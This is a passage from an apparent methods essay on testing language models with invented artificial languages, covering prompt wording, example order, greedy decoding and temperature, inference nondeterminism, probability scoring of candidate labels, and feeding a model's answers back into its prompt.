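{'shape':2,'colour':'orange','amount':1,'word':'giniwite'}
{'shape':3,'colour':'orange','amount':2,'word':'winisu'}
...
{'shape':1,'colour':'green','amount':3,'word':'
```

Both studies gave their model a memorisation test, with very different results:

| | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | none | role, task and form of the answer |
| Kind of prompt | text to continue | chat messages |
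| Pairs in the prompt | 23 | 15 |
| Order of the pairs | not reported | shuffled before each task |
| Languages | unstructured to highly structured | unstructured |
| Labels reproduced correctly | 92.6% | 45.3% |

Llama 3 reproduced fewer than half of the labels, although it nearly always picked the right one when it only had to choose between candidates. Its languages consisted of random syllables, which may have made them harder, but this lack of structure is unlikely to explain the whole gap with GPT-3.5. Even if all 17 of GPT-3.5's errors fell in the two least structured languages, it would have reproduced 29 of their 46 labels, or 63%.

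The model, the instruction and the chat format also differ between the studies, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The wording is one possible cause, because a model that takes "generating a word" literally may invent a label when the memorisation test requires an existing one.

A neutral request such as "Complete the last line" fits both the memorisation test and the generalisation test. "Give the word listed for this item" would be clearer, but it makes no sense for a new meaning. If each test had its own wording, the wording could cause a gap between memorisation and generalisation scores.

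### Whether to explain the task

Galke and colleagues left out a task description to avoid bias. A description can easily give away the expected answer. For example, "combine the parts of the words" tells a model to use rules, and "find the word in the list" tells it to copy. Even the phrase "artificial language" could bias a model towards a regular grammar. Models also interpret the same instruction differently, which can create differences between them that are unrelated to the language.

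A prompt that contains only a list of examples can work well. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) tested a version of GPT-3.5 trained to follow instructions, and Llama 2 without such training, on new combinations of familiar features. They tried several prompts and got good results from the examples alone. The other prompts produced the same overall pattern.

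The argument against a bare list is that chat models are trained to respond to requests, and a bare list doesn't contain one. The model might explain the list, add ten more lines or ask what the user wants. An automatic scorer would count all of these as errors, so the model would seem unable to do the task even though the prompt never stated it.

Instructions also make the comparison with people fairer, since participants in an experiment know what they have to do. Kouwenhoven and colleagues kept their system prompt as close as possible to the instructions for human participants. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, they chose an instruction-tuned model so that they could tell it that communication had to succeed. They acknowledge that this choice may affect how the model's own preferences show up in the language.

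The prompt for the game includes an instruction to give a word from which a partner can guess the meaning. This discourages a model from using one word for several meanings. If the words become more distinct, the instruction may be part of the cause.

### What a description adds to the examples

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, compared prompts with and without a description on nine tasks with artificial alphabets. In one task, the model had to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of zeros. All but one of the tasks had yes-or-no answers. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and the figures below are averages over all tasks and numbers of examples:

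| Model | Examples only | Examples and description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 56% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 50% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 50% | 48% |

The description made a large difference to the two OpenAI models and almost none to the others. Part of this difference comes from answers that the scoring program could not read and counted as wrong. With two examples and no description, the four models averaged 9% on a yes-or-no task about mazes. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so most of the answers must have been unreadable. With 100 examples and no description, the average was 77%, the highest for any prompt on that task.

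De Wynter also replaced the words of the description with random ones. With few examples, accuracy was low and sometimes zero. With more examples, it approached or matched the accuracy with the real descriptions, so by then accuracy evidently depended mostly on the examples.

A simplified calculation, adapted from de Wynter's formula, shows why this could happen. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and each part of the prompt multiplies the odds of the right one. If the description multiplies them by 4 and each example by 2, two examples have the same effect as the description. Twenty-three examples multiply the odds by 2²³, or about 8.4 million, so the description's factor of 4 makes little difference.

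The calculation assumes that each example independently favours the right answer. Examples that fit copying and rule use equally well don't change the odds, however many the researcher adds. Even with a long list of such examples, a one-sentence hint about how the words are formed could still determine the answer, especially if the test items don't separate the two strategies.

An instruction can also ask the model to reason in steps before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). In de Wynter's experiments this produced the best average result on four of the nine tasks, but accuracy fell faster than with any other prompt as the test items became less like the examples, which matters for a test of generalisation. Step-by-step reasoning also changes the task from continuing a list, as GPT-3.5 had to do, to solving a puzzle, because the model writes out steps such as "*fas* means shape 1" before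 it answers.

### JSON, tables and sentences

The layout can make some relationships easier to find than others. In JSON, every line repeats the attribute names next to their values. This suits copying, because a memorisation question matches an earlier line exactly up to the label.

A table names the attributes once, at the top, so the model has to connect each value with a heading many lines away. Sentences such as "Shape 4 moving north-east is a *fak-a*" might help a model recognise similar directions, but their English grammar presents the label as a noun, so the model may add a plural or an article.

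The order of the attributes could matter too. In B4 the shape comes before the direction in each word, and the reconstructed prompt lists them in the same order. A model could therefore match the values to the parts of the word by position. Listing the direction first in the prompt would show how much the model relies on this shared order.

Neither Galke and colleagues nor Kouwenhoven and colleagues report comparing their JSON-style lists with another layout. Research on other tasks suggests that layout affects models differently. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which labelling multiple-choice options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four models. It also cites 2024 work by Voronov and colleagues, which found that no format was consistently the best across models. Choosing the best layout for one model may therefore put another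 at a disadvantage.

### Completion prompts and chat templates

A completion prompt is plain text that the model continues. The reconstructed prompt for GPT-3.5 ends with an opening quotation mark, and the label comes immediately after it, as on every earlier line of the prompt.

A chat model instead receives its text in a template, with special markers that show where each message begins and ends. In the prompt for Llama 3, the unfinished line also ends with a quotation mark, but the template then closes the user's message and opens the model's reply. These markers separate the quotation mark from the label, unlike in the examples. The reply should complete the unfinished line, but the model might begin with another quotation mark, a complete new line or "The word is".

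The template could reduce memorisation as well as generalisation, because copying a label depends on recognising the place where it belongs. If the software allows it, the researcher can put the unfinished line at the start of the model's reply, so that the label again follows it directly. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the template throughout. Running the same list both ways on one model would show how much of Llama 3's difficulty came from the template.

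### The number of examples

For a language with *n* shapes and *m* directions, the smallest balanced set of examples is one full row and one full column of the grid of combinations. The row and column share one cell, so this takes *n* + *m* − 1 examples. With four shapes and four directions, seven examples include every shape and direction at least once and leave nine combinations for the test.

Such a short list makes copying easy to detect, because each missing combination shares its shape with only one example and its direction with only one other. But most parts occur only once, so a model has little evidence of where to divide a word into stem and ending.

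More examples make the parts easier to find. They can also make copying more accurate, because a new scene is more likely to closely resemble an example with the right ending, as may have happened with *fas-huif*.

In de Wynter's experiments, average accuracy was highest with 50 or 100 examples on seven of the nine tasks. Tests with invented languages usually have far fewer examples. A language with four shapes and four directions, for instance, has only 16 meanings. Repeating examples would not solve this, because Ghosh and colleagues found that repetition made in-context learning worse. A language with ten values for each of two attributes would have 100 meanings, enough for 50 examples and 50 questions. The researcher could then check whether more examples raise a low generalisation score before concluding that the model cannot use the rule.

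### The order of the examples

Language models tend to use information near the beginning of a prompt (a primacy effect) or near its end (a recency effect) better than information in the middle. In a memorisation test, a pair in the middle of the list may therefore be harder to retrieve. In a generalisation test, the recency effect may lead a model to copy an ending from the last few lines, even if an earlier example is more similar to the test item.

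Kouwenhoven and colleagues shuffle the vocabulary before each task to reduce these effects, so that no one pair always has the best position. But with one random order per question, a language can still score higher because its difficult pairs happened to be near the end.

A researcher can reduce this element of luck by using the same set of orders for every language. For 23 pairs, one way to make the set is to shuffle the list once and then move the first line to the end 22 times. Across the resulting 23 orders, each pair occupies each position once. Each pair keeps nearly the same neighbours throughout, so a second set from a new shuffle is a useful check.

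#### Grouping related examples

Neighbours matter because they can make a rule easier to see. Here are the same five examples of a small language in two orders:

| Line | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shape 1, angle 0: fas-a | shape 3, angle 0: pok-a |
| 2 | shape 1, angle 90: fas-e | shape 1, angle 90: fas-e |
| 3 | shape 1, angle 180: fas-i | shape 2, angle 0: muif-a |
| 4 | shape 2, angle 0: muif-a | shape 1, angle 180: fas-i |
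| 5 | shape 3, angle 0: pok-a | shape 1, angle 0: fas-a |

In the first three lines of the blocked order, the meanings differ only in angle and the labels differ only in their endings. In the interleaved order, both attributes change from each line to the next until the last two lines.

Russin and colleagues tested this difference with a task from an earlier experiment on people. The task had 25 coloured animals, one for each combination of five colours and five kinds of animal, each placed on a five-by-five grid. One feature determined the column and the other the row. For example, if blue meant column 3 and alligator meant row 2, the blue alligator was at (3, 2).

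Learners saw the positions of nine of the 25 animals: all the animals of one colour, and one kind of animal in every colour. The blocked condition showed one of these groups before the other, while the interleaved condition mixed them. Learners then had to locate the other 16 animals. In the original experiment, 47 of 58 people (81%) generalised after blocked examples and 36 of 60 (60%) after interleaved ones.

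GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 received the nine examples as text, without instructions. Both generalised well and did significantly better with blocked examples. Every animal had its own position, so copying a whole position from the prompt would always have been wrong. When the models answered correctly, they must have combined a column from one example with a row from another.

*Human Curriculum Effects Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024), an earlier version of the study, included two more conditions from the human experiment. Both models again did better when the examples came in runs that varied one feature at a time.

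Russin and colleagues also rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that changing either the colour or the animal changed both coordinates. Both models then did much worse. The rotated task resembles a language in which every part of a word depends on both shape and direction.

The advantage of blocking may not apply to every model. Russin and colleagues trained small networks on thousands of similar tasks, always with blocked examples, and these networks also did better on new tasks when the examples were blocked. Further experiments confirmed that the training data determined whether the advantage appeared. They speculate that large language models acquire it from ordinary writing, where consecutive examples often belong together. Newer models have different training data, so researchers need to test the effect again.

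De Wynter found that shuffling the examples made little difference to average accuracy, which seems to conflict with Russin and colleagues' results. But De Wynter compared arbitrary orders with each other, whereas Russin and colleagues compared an arbitrary order with one that grouped related examples. De Wynter's prompts also contained up to 100 examples, which leaves less room for a helpful order to improve accuracy.

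The blocked list above ends with two labels in *-a*, so in a test of copying, a model biased towards recent endings may write *-a* too often. Presenting the two groups in both orders would help to separate this bias from the benefit of seeing the pattern.

### How much wording matters in newer models

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's performance when its prompt changes slightly. Early studies treated it mainly as a weakness of the models. Hua and colleagues cite Sclar and colleagues (2023) among the studies that reported it, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) on the influence of task instructions.

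Hua and colleagues tested whether the scoring method partly explains why models' scores change with the wording of the prompt. They gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 the questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 wordings. They scored the answers first by conventional methods, such as matching text or comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and then by asking another language model whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

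Under conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The conventional scoring method therefore caused many of the apparent failures.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models kept the same ranking from one wording to another. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average rank correlations for the same four open models were:

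| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The judge made the rankings more stable on all three, but with a correlation of 0.50 they still change a lot. Including the three proprietary models raises the correlation on GPQA Diamond to 0.90, perhaps because larger differences in ability make models easier to rank.

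Human annotators then checked the answers to all 12 wordings of 300 questions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that wording has little effect, but the other 27% of questions had both correct and incorrect answers. Such differences can cancel out in a large benchmark, but in a generalisation test with 13 questions, a single changed answer moves the score by almost eight percentage points.

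For invented words, a simpler remedy than a judge is a fixed rule for finding the label in the reply, for example by removing quotation marks and phrases such as "The word is". A judge isn't needed to recognise synonyms, because a word like *fas-huif* has none, and a lenient judge might accept a misspelling that the researcher wants to count as an error. On a mathematics benchmark where the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, it gave almost the same stability as the judge (0.96 for both).

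Answers without a usable label need to be counted separately. When de Wynter excluded them, some effects became larger, others became smaller, and the weakness of chain-of-thought prompts on unfamiliar items became hard to see. Reporting the score both with and without these answers avoids having to choose one.

Scoring does not account for all prompt sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the output score of each of 50 open models into the effects of individual parts of the prompt and of combinations of parts, then measures how these effects change after a small edit to the prompt. This can reveal a change even when the model's final answer stays the same.

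Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It was also lower when the prompt contained examples, the only one of these factors that is part of prompt design. A test with an invented language necessarily includes examples, so results from prompts without them are a poor guide to how sensitive such a test will be.

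### Running several prompts

Since no single wording is neutral, a researcher can choose several in advance and treat the differences between them as part of the result:

1. Write the wordings before running the test. A useful set would be the bare list, the list with "Complete the last line", a fuller description of the task, and a nonsense text as long as that description. Leave out words such as "rule", "pattern" and "combine".
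2. Use every wording for both memorisation and generalisation, with the same questions and the same five orders of examples.
3. Try the prompts on a spare language to find formatting problems. Then fix the prompts and the rule for extracting labels, and do not use the spare language in the results.
4. Run every combination. Four wordings, five orders and the 36 questions of the GPT-3.5 study make 720 prompts per language, or 7,200 for ten languages.
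5. Report the score for each wording, along with the mean, the standard deviation, the lowest and highest scores, and the number of questions whose answers changed. Do not report only the best wording.

In a comparison of structured and unstructured languages, the difference between their scores matters more than the average. If structured languages score higher under all four wordings, the choice of wording is unlikely to explain the result. If they score higher only with the fuller description, the researcher should report that the effect depends on that description.

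A fifth prompt can say that the words consist of reusable parts. Its results belong in a separate column because it reveals the rule. If a model builds *fas-huif* only with this prompt, it can combine the parts once told that they exist, but the result does not show that it can identify them from the list.

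## Getting an answer out of the model: greedy decoding, sampling and probabilities

Researchers usually have the model generate a label, either by always taking the most probable token or by drawing tokens at random. The alternative is to supply a few labels and compare the probabilities the model gives them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used both methods on the same languages, and Llama 3's score was more than twice as high when the labels were supplied.

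### Softmax and temperature

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With *z* for a token's logit and *T* for the temperature:

```
probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j
```

Dividing the logits by a low temperature widens the differences between them, which makes the most likely token even more likely. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs take the token with the highest logit instead.

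Suppose a model has to name shape 3 at 360 degrees. It has already written *muif-*, and only three endings are plausible:

| Label | Logit of the ending | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muif-i | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| muif-a | 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| muif-e | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

If *muif-i* is right, the expected accuracy on this question is 55% at temperature 1, 62% at 0.7 and 100% at zero. If *muif-a* is right, the figures are 33%, 30% and 0%. The score under greedy decoding depends only on whether the correct answer is the most probable one, however small the margin.

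### When greedy decoding misses the most probable label

Most labels take several tokens, and greedy decoding settles each one before it looks at the next. The result can differ from the label with the highest overall probability. Suppose the model is unsure about the stem:

| Stem | Probability of the stem | Best ending | Probability of the ending | Probability of the whole label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
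| fas- | 0.55 | -a | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| muif- | 0.45 | -i | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Greedy decoding picks *fas-*, which has a probability of 0.55 against 0.45 for *muif-*, and then produces *fas-a*. But the complete word *muif-i* is almost twice as probable as *fas-a*. The model would write *muif-i* in 41% of draws at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. A researcher who saw only *fas-a* would conclude that the model had confused the shapes.

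In a language with four stems and four endings, a program can avoid this problem by computing the probability of all 16 combinations. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies no longer provide.

### What a single answer hides

Greedy decoding is convenient because each question needs one request and has one answer to score, and a lucky draw can't raise the result. However, the answer doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or almost tied between two options. The model would also write *muif-i* if the logits were 2.00 and 1.99, or 12 and 1.

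*What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* uses a convergence score to measure how similar different learners' labels are for the same new scene. The recurrent networks agreed more when the language was more structured. GPT-3.5 gave only one answer per scene, so it has no convergence score, and its variation can't be compared with that among the people and networks in the study.

Ten answers sampled from GPT-3.5 would vary, but they would all come from the same weights and the same prompt, so sampling them would not be equivalent to testing ten people, who differ in what they noticed and remembered during the lesson. Changing the order of the examples between draws would add some variation in what the model picks up from the prompt.

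Temperature also affects how much the answers vary. In the *muif-* example, two draws agree 42% of the time at temperature 1 and 49% at 0.7. A claim that a model varies less than people therefore needs to state the temperature. Temperature 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding contributed to the repeated labels in their evolved languages. They suggest trying a higher temperature, which might make the model produce more novel words.

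### Temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Galke and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make GPT-3.5's answers deterministic. Even at this setting, a model on a shared server can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

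The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics chip and got the same result every time. The lab found that it is mostly wrong to explain the differences by saying that the chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each time, though this is a common explanation.

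The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits at different times. The user cannot see or control this.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

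#### How much this matters for short labels

The 1,000 texts were identical for their first 102 tokens, far longer than any invented word. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens" and eight with "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace. Even a short answer is safe from such differences only if the model clearly prefers one token at every step.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured where the changes occur. They ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in batches of 32, and compared the model's top-ranked token at 32,640 positions. Batching changed that token at 62 positions, or 0.19%. In all 62, the two leading logits had been less than 0.05 apart, which is a split of at most 51% to 49% if only two tokens are plausible. Running the text alone a second time changed none of the top-ranked tokens.

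The effect of batching depended heavily on numerical precision. In another comparison on the same number of choices, batching changed none of them with 32-bit numbers, 45 with float16 and 320 with bfloat16. The last two are both 16-bit formats, but bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also cite rates of 0.3% to 1.3% for other models. If a label takes five tokens, the 360 answers in the GPT-3.5 study involve 1,800 token choices, and at these rates between 5 and 23 of those choices would change. This is only a rough estimate because the rates come from ordinary benchmarks. Copying a label probably involves few near ties, so most changes would affect new scenes, especially in unstructured languages, where the examples favour no particular answer.

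Longer answers are much more likely to change. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed by at least one token between the two batch sizes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A rounding difference in an early token can change all the steps that follow. Changing the number or type of graphics chips can have the same effect as changing the batch size.

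#### Making a run repeatable

Random draws come from a number generator that starts from a value called a seed. Fixing the seed makes the draws repeatable but doesn't prevent differences caused by rounding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. To prevent those, the server has to give the same result whatever else is in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that does this in SGLang, a free program for running open models. A researcher with a small model can also use 32-bit numbers, which takes about twice the memory and computation.

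Repeating a few prompts is a useful check, but only with prompts from the actual test. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no differences at any batch size they tried when the text was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the leading logits at more than half of the points. A researcher who checked only the longer text would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

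The same rounding affects random sampling and probability scoring, because it shifts the probabilities both rely on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore studies changes in token probabilities rather than in the text. If the gap between two labels' probabilities is smaller than the variation in a single label's probability between repeated runs, the gap is not meaningful.

### Which models still accept a temperature

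Many leading models no longer let the user choose greedy decoding at all:

| Model | Temperature setting |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | developers should leave it out |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | not available |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | available only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | ignored |
| Open models on the researcher's own computer | any value |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature and warns that some values return an error. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature unless they have turned reasoning off, which they cannot do with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has also fixed the temperature of a recent Kimi model, although users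 can change it on some older ones.

Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0. According to the software developer Schmalbach, who summarises Google's later migration guide, Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting and future models will reject it. Schmalbach points out that a successful request doesn't show that the model still behaves as before. A script that sets the temperature to zero could run without an error while the model samples at random, and the researcher would report random draws as greedy answers.

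Each answer from models like these is one random sample, so a test needs to send the same prompt several times. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra also reason before they answer, so their answers vary partly because their reasoning does. Repeating the GPT-3.5 design as closely as possible requires an open model.

### Choosing a label against writing it

Probability scoring chooses an answer without generating text. The program puts each candidate label where the answer belongs and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the label's tokens. The label with the highest probability counts as the model's choice.

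Kouwenhoven and colleagues used this method for the guessing test at the start of their naming game. They had first asked the model to pick an option, as in a multiple-choice exam, but found its answers too unreliable to use.

Each of their 15 simulations began with a new language for the 27 meanings. The labels, such as *watopo* and *nafa*, consisted of two to four random syllables. Fifteen pairs were in the prompt, and Llama 3 70B had to find the label for each of these 15 meanings. It took the same test again by writing the labels with greedy decoding:

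| Method | Average correct | Standard deviation across simulations | Correct labels out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among candidates by probability | 97.3% | 3.1 points | 14.6 |
| Writing the label | 45.3% | 15.2 points | 6.8 |

The right label was in the prompt both times. The model evidently connected the meaning with the label well enough to recognise the label, but could not reliably reproduce it.

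Writing a label is harder for a model than choosing one from a short list. In the guessing test, the right label only has to be more probable than a few others. If the test had four or five options, as the later communication game did, random choice would be right 20% to 25% of the time. When the model writes a label, it has to pick the right continuation from all possible strings at every step. If it copies each syllable correctly 77% of the time, it gets a three-syllable label right only 46% of the time.

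Random syllables also give the model many chances to make mistakes, because different labels often share a syllable. Kouwenhoven and colleagues drew from 40 syllables, and 15 labels contain about 45 in total. By chance, about two-thirds of the syllables in a label also occur elsewhere in the list. After writing *wa*, the model may continue with whatever follows *wa* in a different label. Llama 3's wrong answers would show whether it made this kind of error.

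Formatting errors can also lower the score, but only when the model writes the answer, because a candidate that the researcher inserts is always correctly formatted.

#### Why GPT-3.5 did so much better

GPT-3.5 wrote 92.6% of the known labels correctly, about twice Llama 3's share. Both studies used greedy decoding, so decoding cannot explain the gap. The model, the prompt and the languages all differed, and the order of the pairs may have differed too. No study has separated these causes. There is some weak evidence against the model being the main cause: Kouwenhoven and colleagues mention that GPT-3.5 behaved similarly to Llama 3 in their early trials, though they give no figures and do not name the version. This suggests that GPT-3.5 might also have struggled with their prompt and languages.

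A researcher could test this by running both prompts on both sets of languages with one open model. If the score changed with the languages, the random syllables would be the likely cause. If it changed with the prompt, the likely cause would be the instructions or the chat format.

### Which score to believe

Kouwenhoven and colleagues relate their result to a dispute about how to test what a language model has learned. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions about language. Reading the probabilities generally gave better results, so a wrong answer did not show that the model lacked the knowledge.

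Hu and Frank (2024) took up the same problem in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They compare language models with young children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question, even though they have the ability being tested. More demanding formats lowered the models' scores, especially for smaller models. On this view, the 97.3% score is closer to what Llama 3 had learned from its prompt, because the 45.3% score also reflects the difficulty of writing it out.

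The argument has limits when the test is whether a model can build a word. The candidates include the answer, so the model only has to recognise it. A model that connected a meaning with only the first syllable of its label could often pick the right label out of five. For a new combination such as *gral-esh-tu*, the researcher has already joined the parts, which is the step a generalisation test is supposed to measure.

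Later results don't settle which method is better. In the endings task of Yang and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B ranked the rule answer first more than twice as often as it wrote it, whereas the stronger Qwen3-8B almost always did both. This fits Hu and Frank's claim that demanding formats hurt weaker models more. But Hua and colleagues found that conventional scoring methods, including comparing the probabilities of answer options, were less stable across prompt wordings.

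Both scores are useful for an invented language, because choosing shows whether the prompt has made the right label more probable than its rivals, and writing shows whether the model can produce it. Researchers should not use one method for known meanings and the other for new ones. With Llama 3, the choice of method alone changed the score by 52 percentage points, and a difference like that could easily be mistaken for a gap between memorisation and generalisation.

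#### Choosing and scoring the candidates

The result of a probability test depends on which candidates the researcher supplies. In a generalisation test, the candidates should include labels copied from the same shape and the same direction, because random alternatives would be too easy to reject.

Each candidate also needs its closing quotation mark. Otherwise the program would compare the probability that the answer *starts* with *muif* with the probability that it starts with *muif-i*. The first can never be lower, so the shorter label would always win or tie.

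Familiar strings also have an advantage. Suppose a model prompted with examples of the artificial language gives the English word *kite* a probability of 0.03 and the invented word *wufk* 0.02. Without the examples, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0001. The examples made *kite* three times as probable and *wufk* 200 times as probable, so they support *wufk* far more strongly, even though *kite* has the higher raw probability. Reporting both the raw probability and the ratio shows how much of the preference existed before the model saw the language.

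This kind of scoring is now difficult on leading commercial models. OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities when reasoning is on, and Anthropic returns an error if a developer fills in the start of Claude Fable 5.2's answer. The alternative is to list the options and ask the model to pick one. Kouwenhoven and colleagues rejected this method for the models of 2024, but newer models may be more reliable at it. A researcher can check by asking each question with the options in several orders.

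### How many samples to draw

If the model's probabilities are available, a program can calculate how often each label would appear, and sampling adds little. Otherwise, the researcher has to estimate those frequencies by sampling repeated answers. An answer with a probability of 10% has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in 10 samples and a 96% chance in 30.

For an overall score, more questions soon become more valuable than more samples. Suppose a model is right half the time on average, but its chance of success varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error of the score is then:

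| Samples per question | 13 questions | 26 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 10 | 9.0 points | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |

Taking ten samples per question instead of one removes about a third of the error. Increasing the number to 100 removes very little more, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions. Ten is therefore a reasonable default, and it happens to match the number of people who learned each language.

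The samples can also cover different orders of the examples. With four wordings, five orders and the 36 questions of the GPT-3.5 study, two draws from each prompt give ten answers per question and wording, or 14,400 requests for ten languages. If the model allows the temperature to be set, the draws should use temperature 1, with one additional greedy answer for comparison with earlier studies.

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) measures how consistently models answer the same multiple-choice questions when asked repeatedly. Agreement is easy to judge when each answer is a single letter. With invented labels, the researcher can report the share of draws that exactly match the most common label and the average production similarity between draws, which shows whether the other labels were near misses or different words.

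The generalisation score is calculated from a complete set of labels, so the researcher should treat the first draw for every question as one learner, the second as another, and so on, rather than first reducing the draws to one typical answer per scene. This gives ten scores per language. The researcher can compare their mean and range with those of the ten people, bearing in mind that the draws all come from a single model.

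Studies should report both the average accuracy over all draws and the accuracy of the most common answer. In the *muif-* example, these would be about 55% and, with enough draws, 100%. A large difference between them is a sign of near ties, which can't be seen with greedy decoding.

Readers who want to repeat the test also need the exact model version, the dates of the requests, the temperature and the reasoning setting. For an open model, they also need the software, numerical precision, batch size and type of graphics chip. If the provider does not let users choose a setting, the report should record that, because a blank could mean either the default or zero.

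## Putting the model's earlier answers back into the prompt

Once a model has answered a question, the program can discard the answer, as Galke and colleagues did, or include it in later prompts. If the answers go back in, the model's mistakes become part of the material it learns from. There are four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the next prompt contains | Closest human situation |
|---|---|---|
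| Independent questions | the original pairs | a new learner for every question |
| Running list | the original pairs and the model's own answers so far | one person naming new scenes in a single sitting |
| Answers with corrections | the answers so far, marked right or wrong or followed by the right label | a lesson |
| Replacement | the model's answers in place of the original labels | speakers whose language changes as they use it |

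Asking all the questions in one chat creates a running list even if the researcher did not intend one, because the chat program sends the earlier messages with each new one.

### How one wrong label becomes evidence

Suppose a prompt contains one full row and one full column of a small regular language, and the model has to name shape 2 at 180 degrees:

```
shape: 1, angle: 0,   word: fas-a
shape: 1, angle: 90,  word: fas-e
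shape: 1, angle: 180, word: fas-i
shape: 1, angle: 270, word: fas-o
shape: 2, angle: 0,   word: muif-a
shape: 3, angle: 0,   word: pok-a
shape: 4, angle: 0,   word: wef-a
shape: 2, angle: 180, word:
```

The right answer for shape 2 at 180 degrees is *muif-i*, but the model copies *muif-a* from the line with the same shape. If the questions are independent, the model loses one point and its later answers are unaffected. If its answers are added to a running list, the next prompt includes "shape: 2, angle: 180, word: muif-a", and the two lines for 180 degrees have different endings. If the model then names shape 3 at 180 degrees *pok-a*, two of the three lines for that angle end in *-a*. For shape 4, *wef-a* is then a sensible inference from the prompt, although it is wrong in the original language. The score no longer distinguishes a model that copies from one that uses the rule its prompt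 supports.

A crude calculation shows how much this can matter. Assume that each 180-degree line counts as one vote for its ending, that the line with the same shape counts as one vote for *-a*, and that the model picks an ending in proportion to the votes. The first question is then a tie. After a right answer, the chance of getting the next question right is 2/3, and after a wrong answer it is 1/3. For the three questions about 180 degrees, the results are:

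| Right answers out of three | Independent questions | Running list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |

The average is 1.5 in both columns, but the running list makes it twice as likely that all three answers are right or all three wrong. Three answers from one running list therefore carry less information than three independent ones, so a researcher who treats them as independent will underestimate the uncertainty.

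Corrections also change the average. If the program adds the right label after each answer, the chances of success on the three questions become 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, for an average of about 1.9 right answers out of three. Later questions are easier because the prompt contains more examples.

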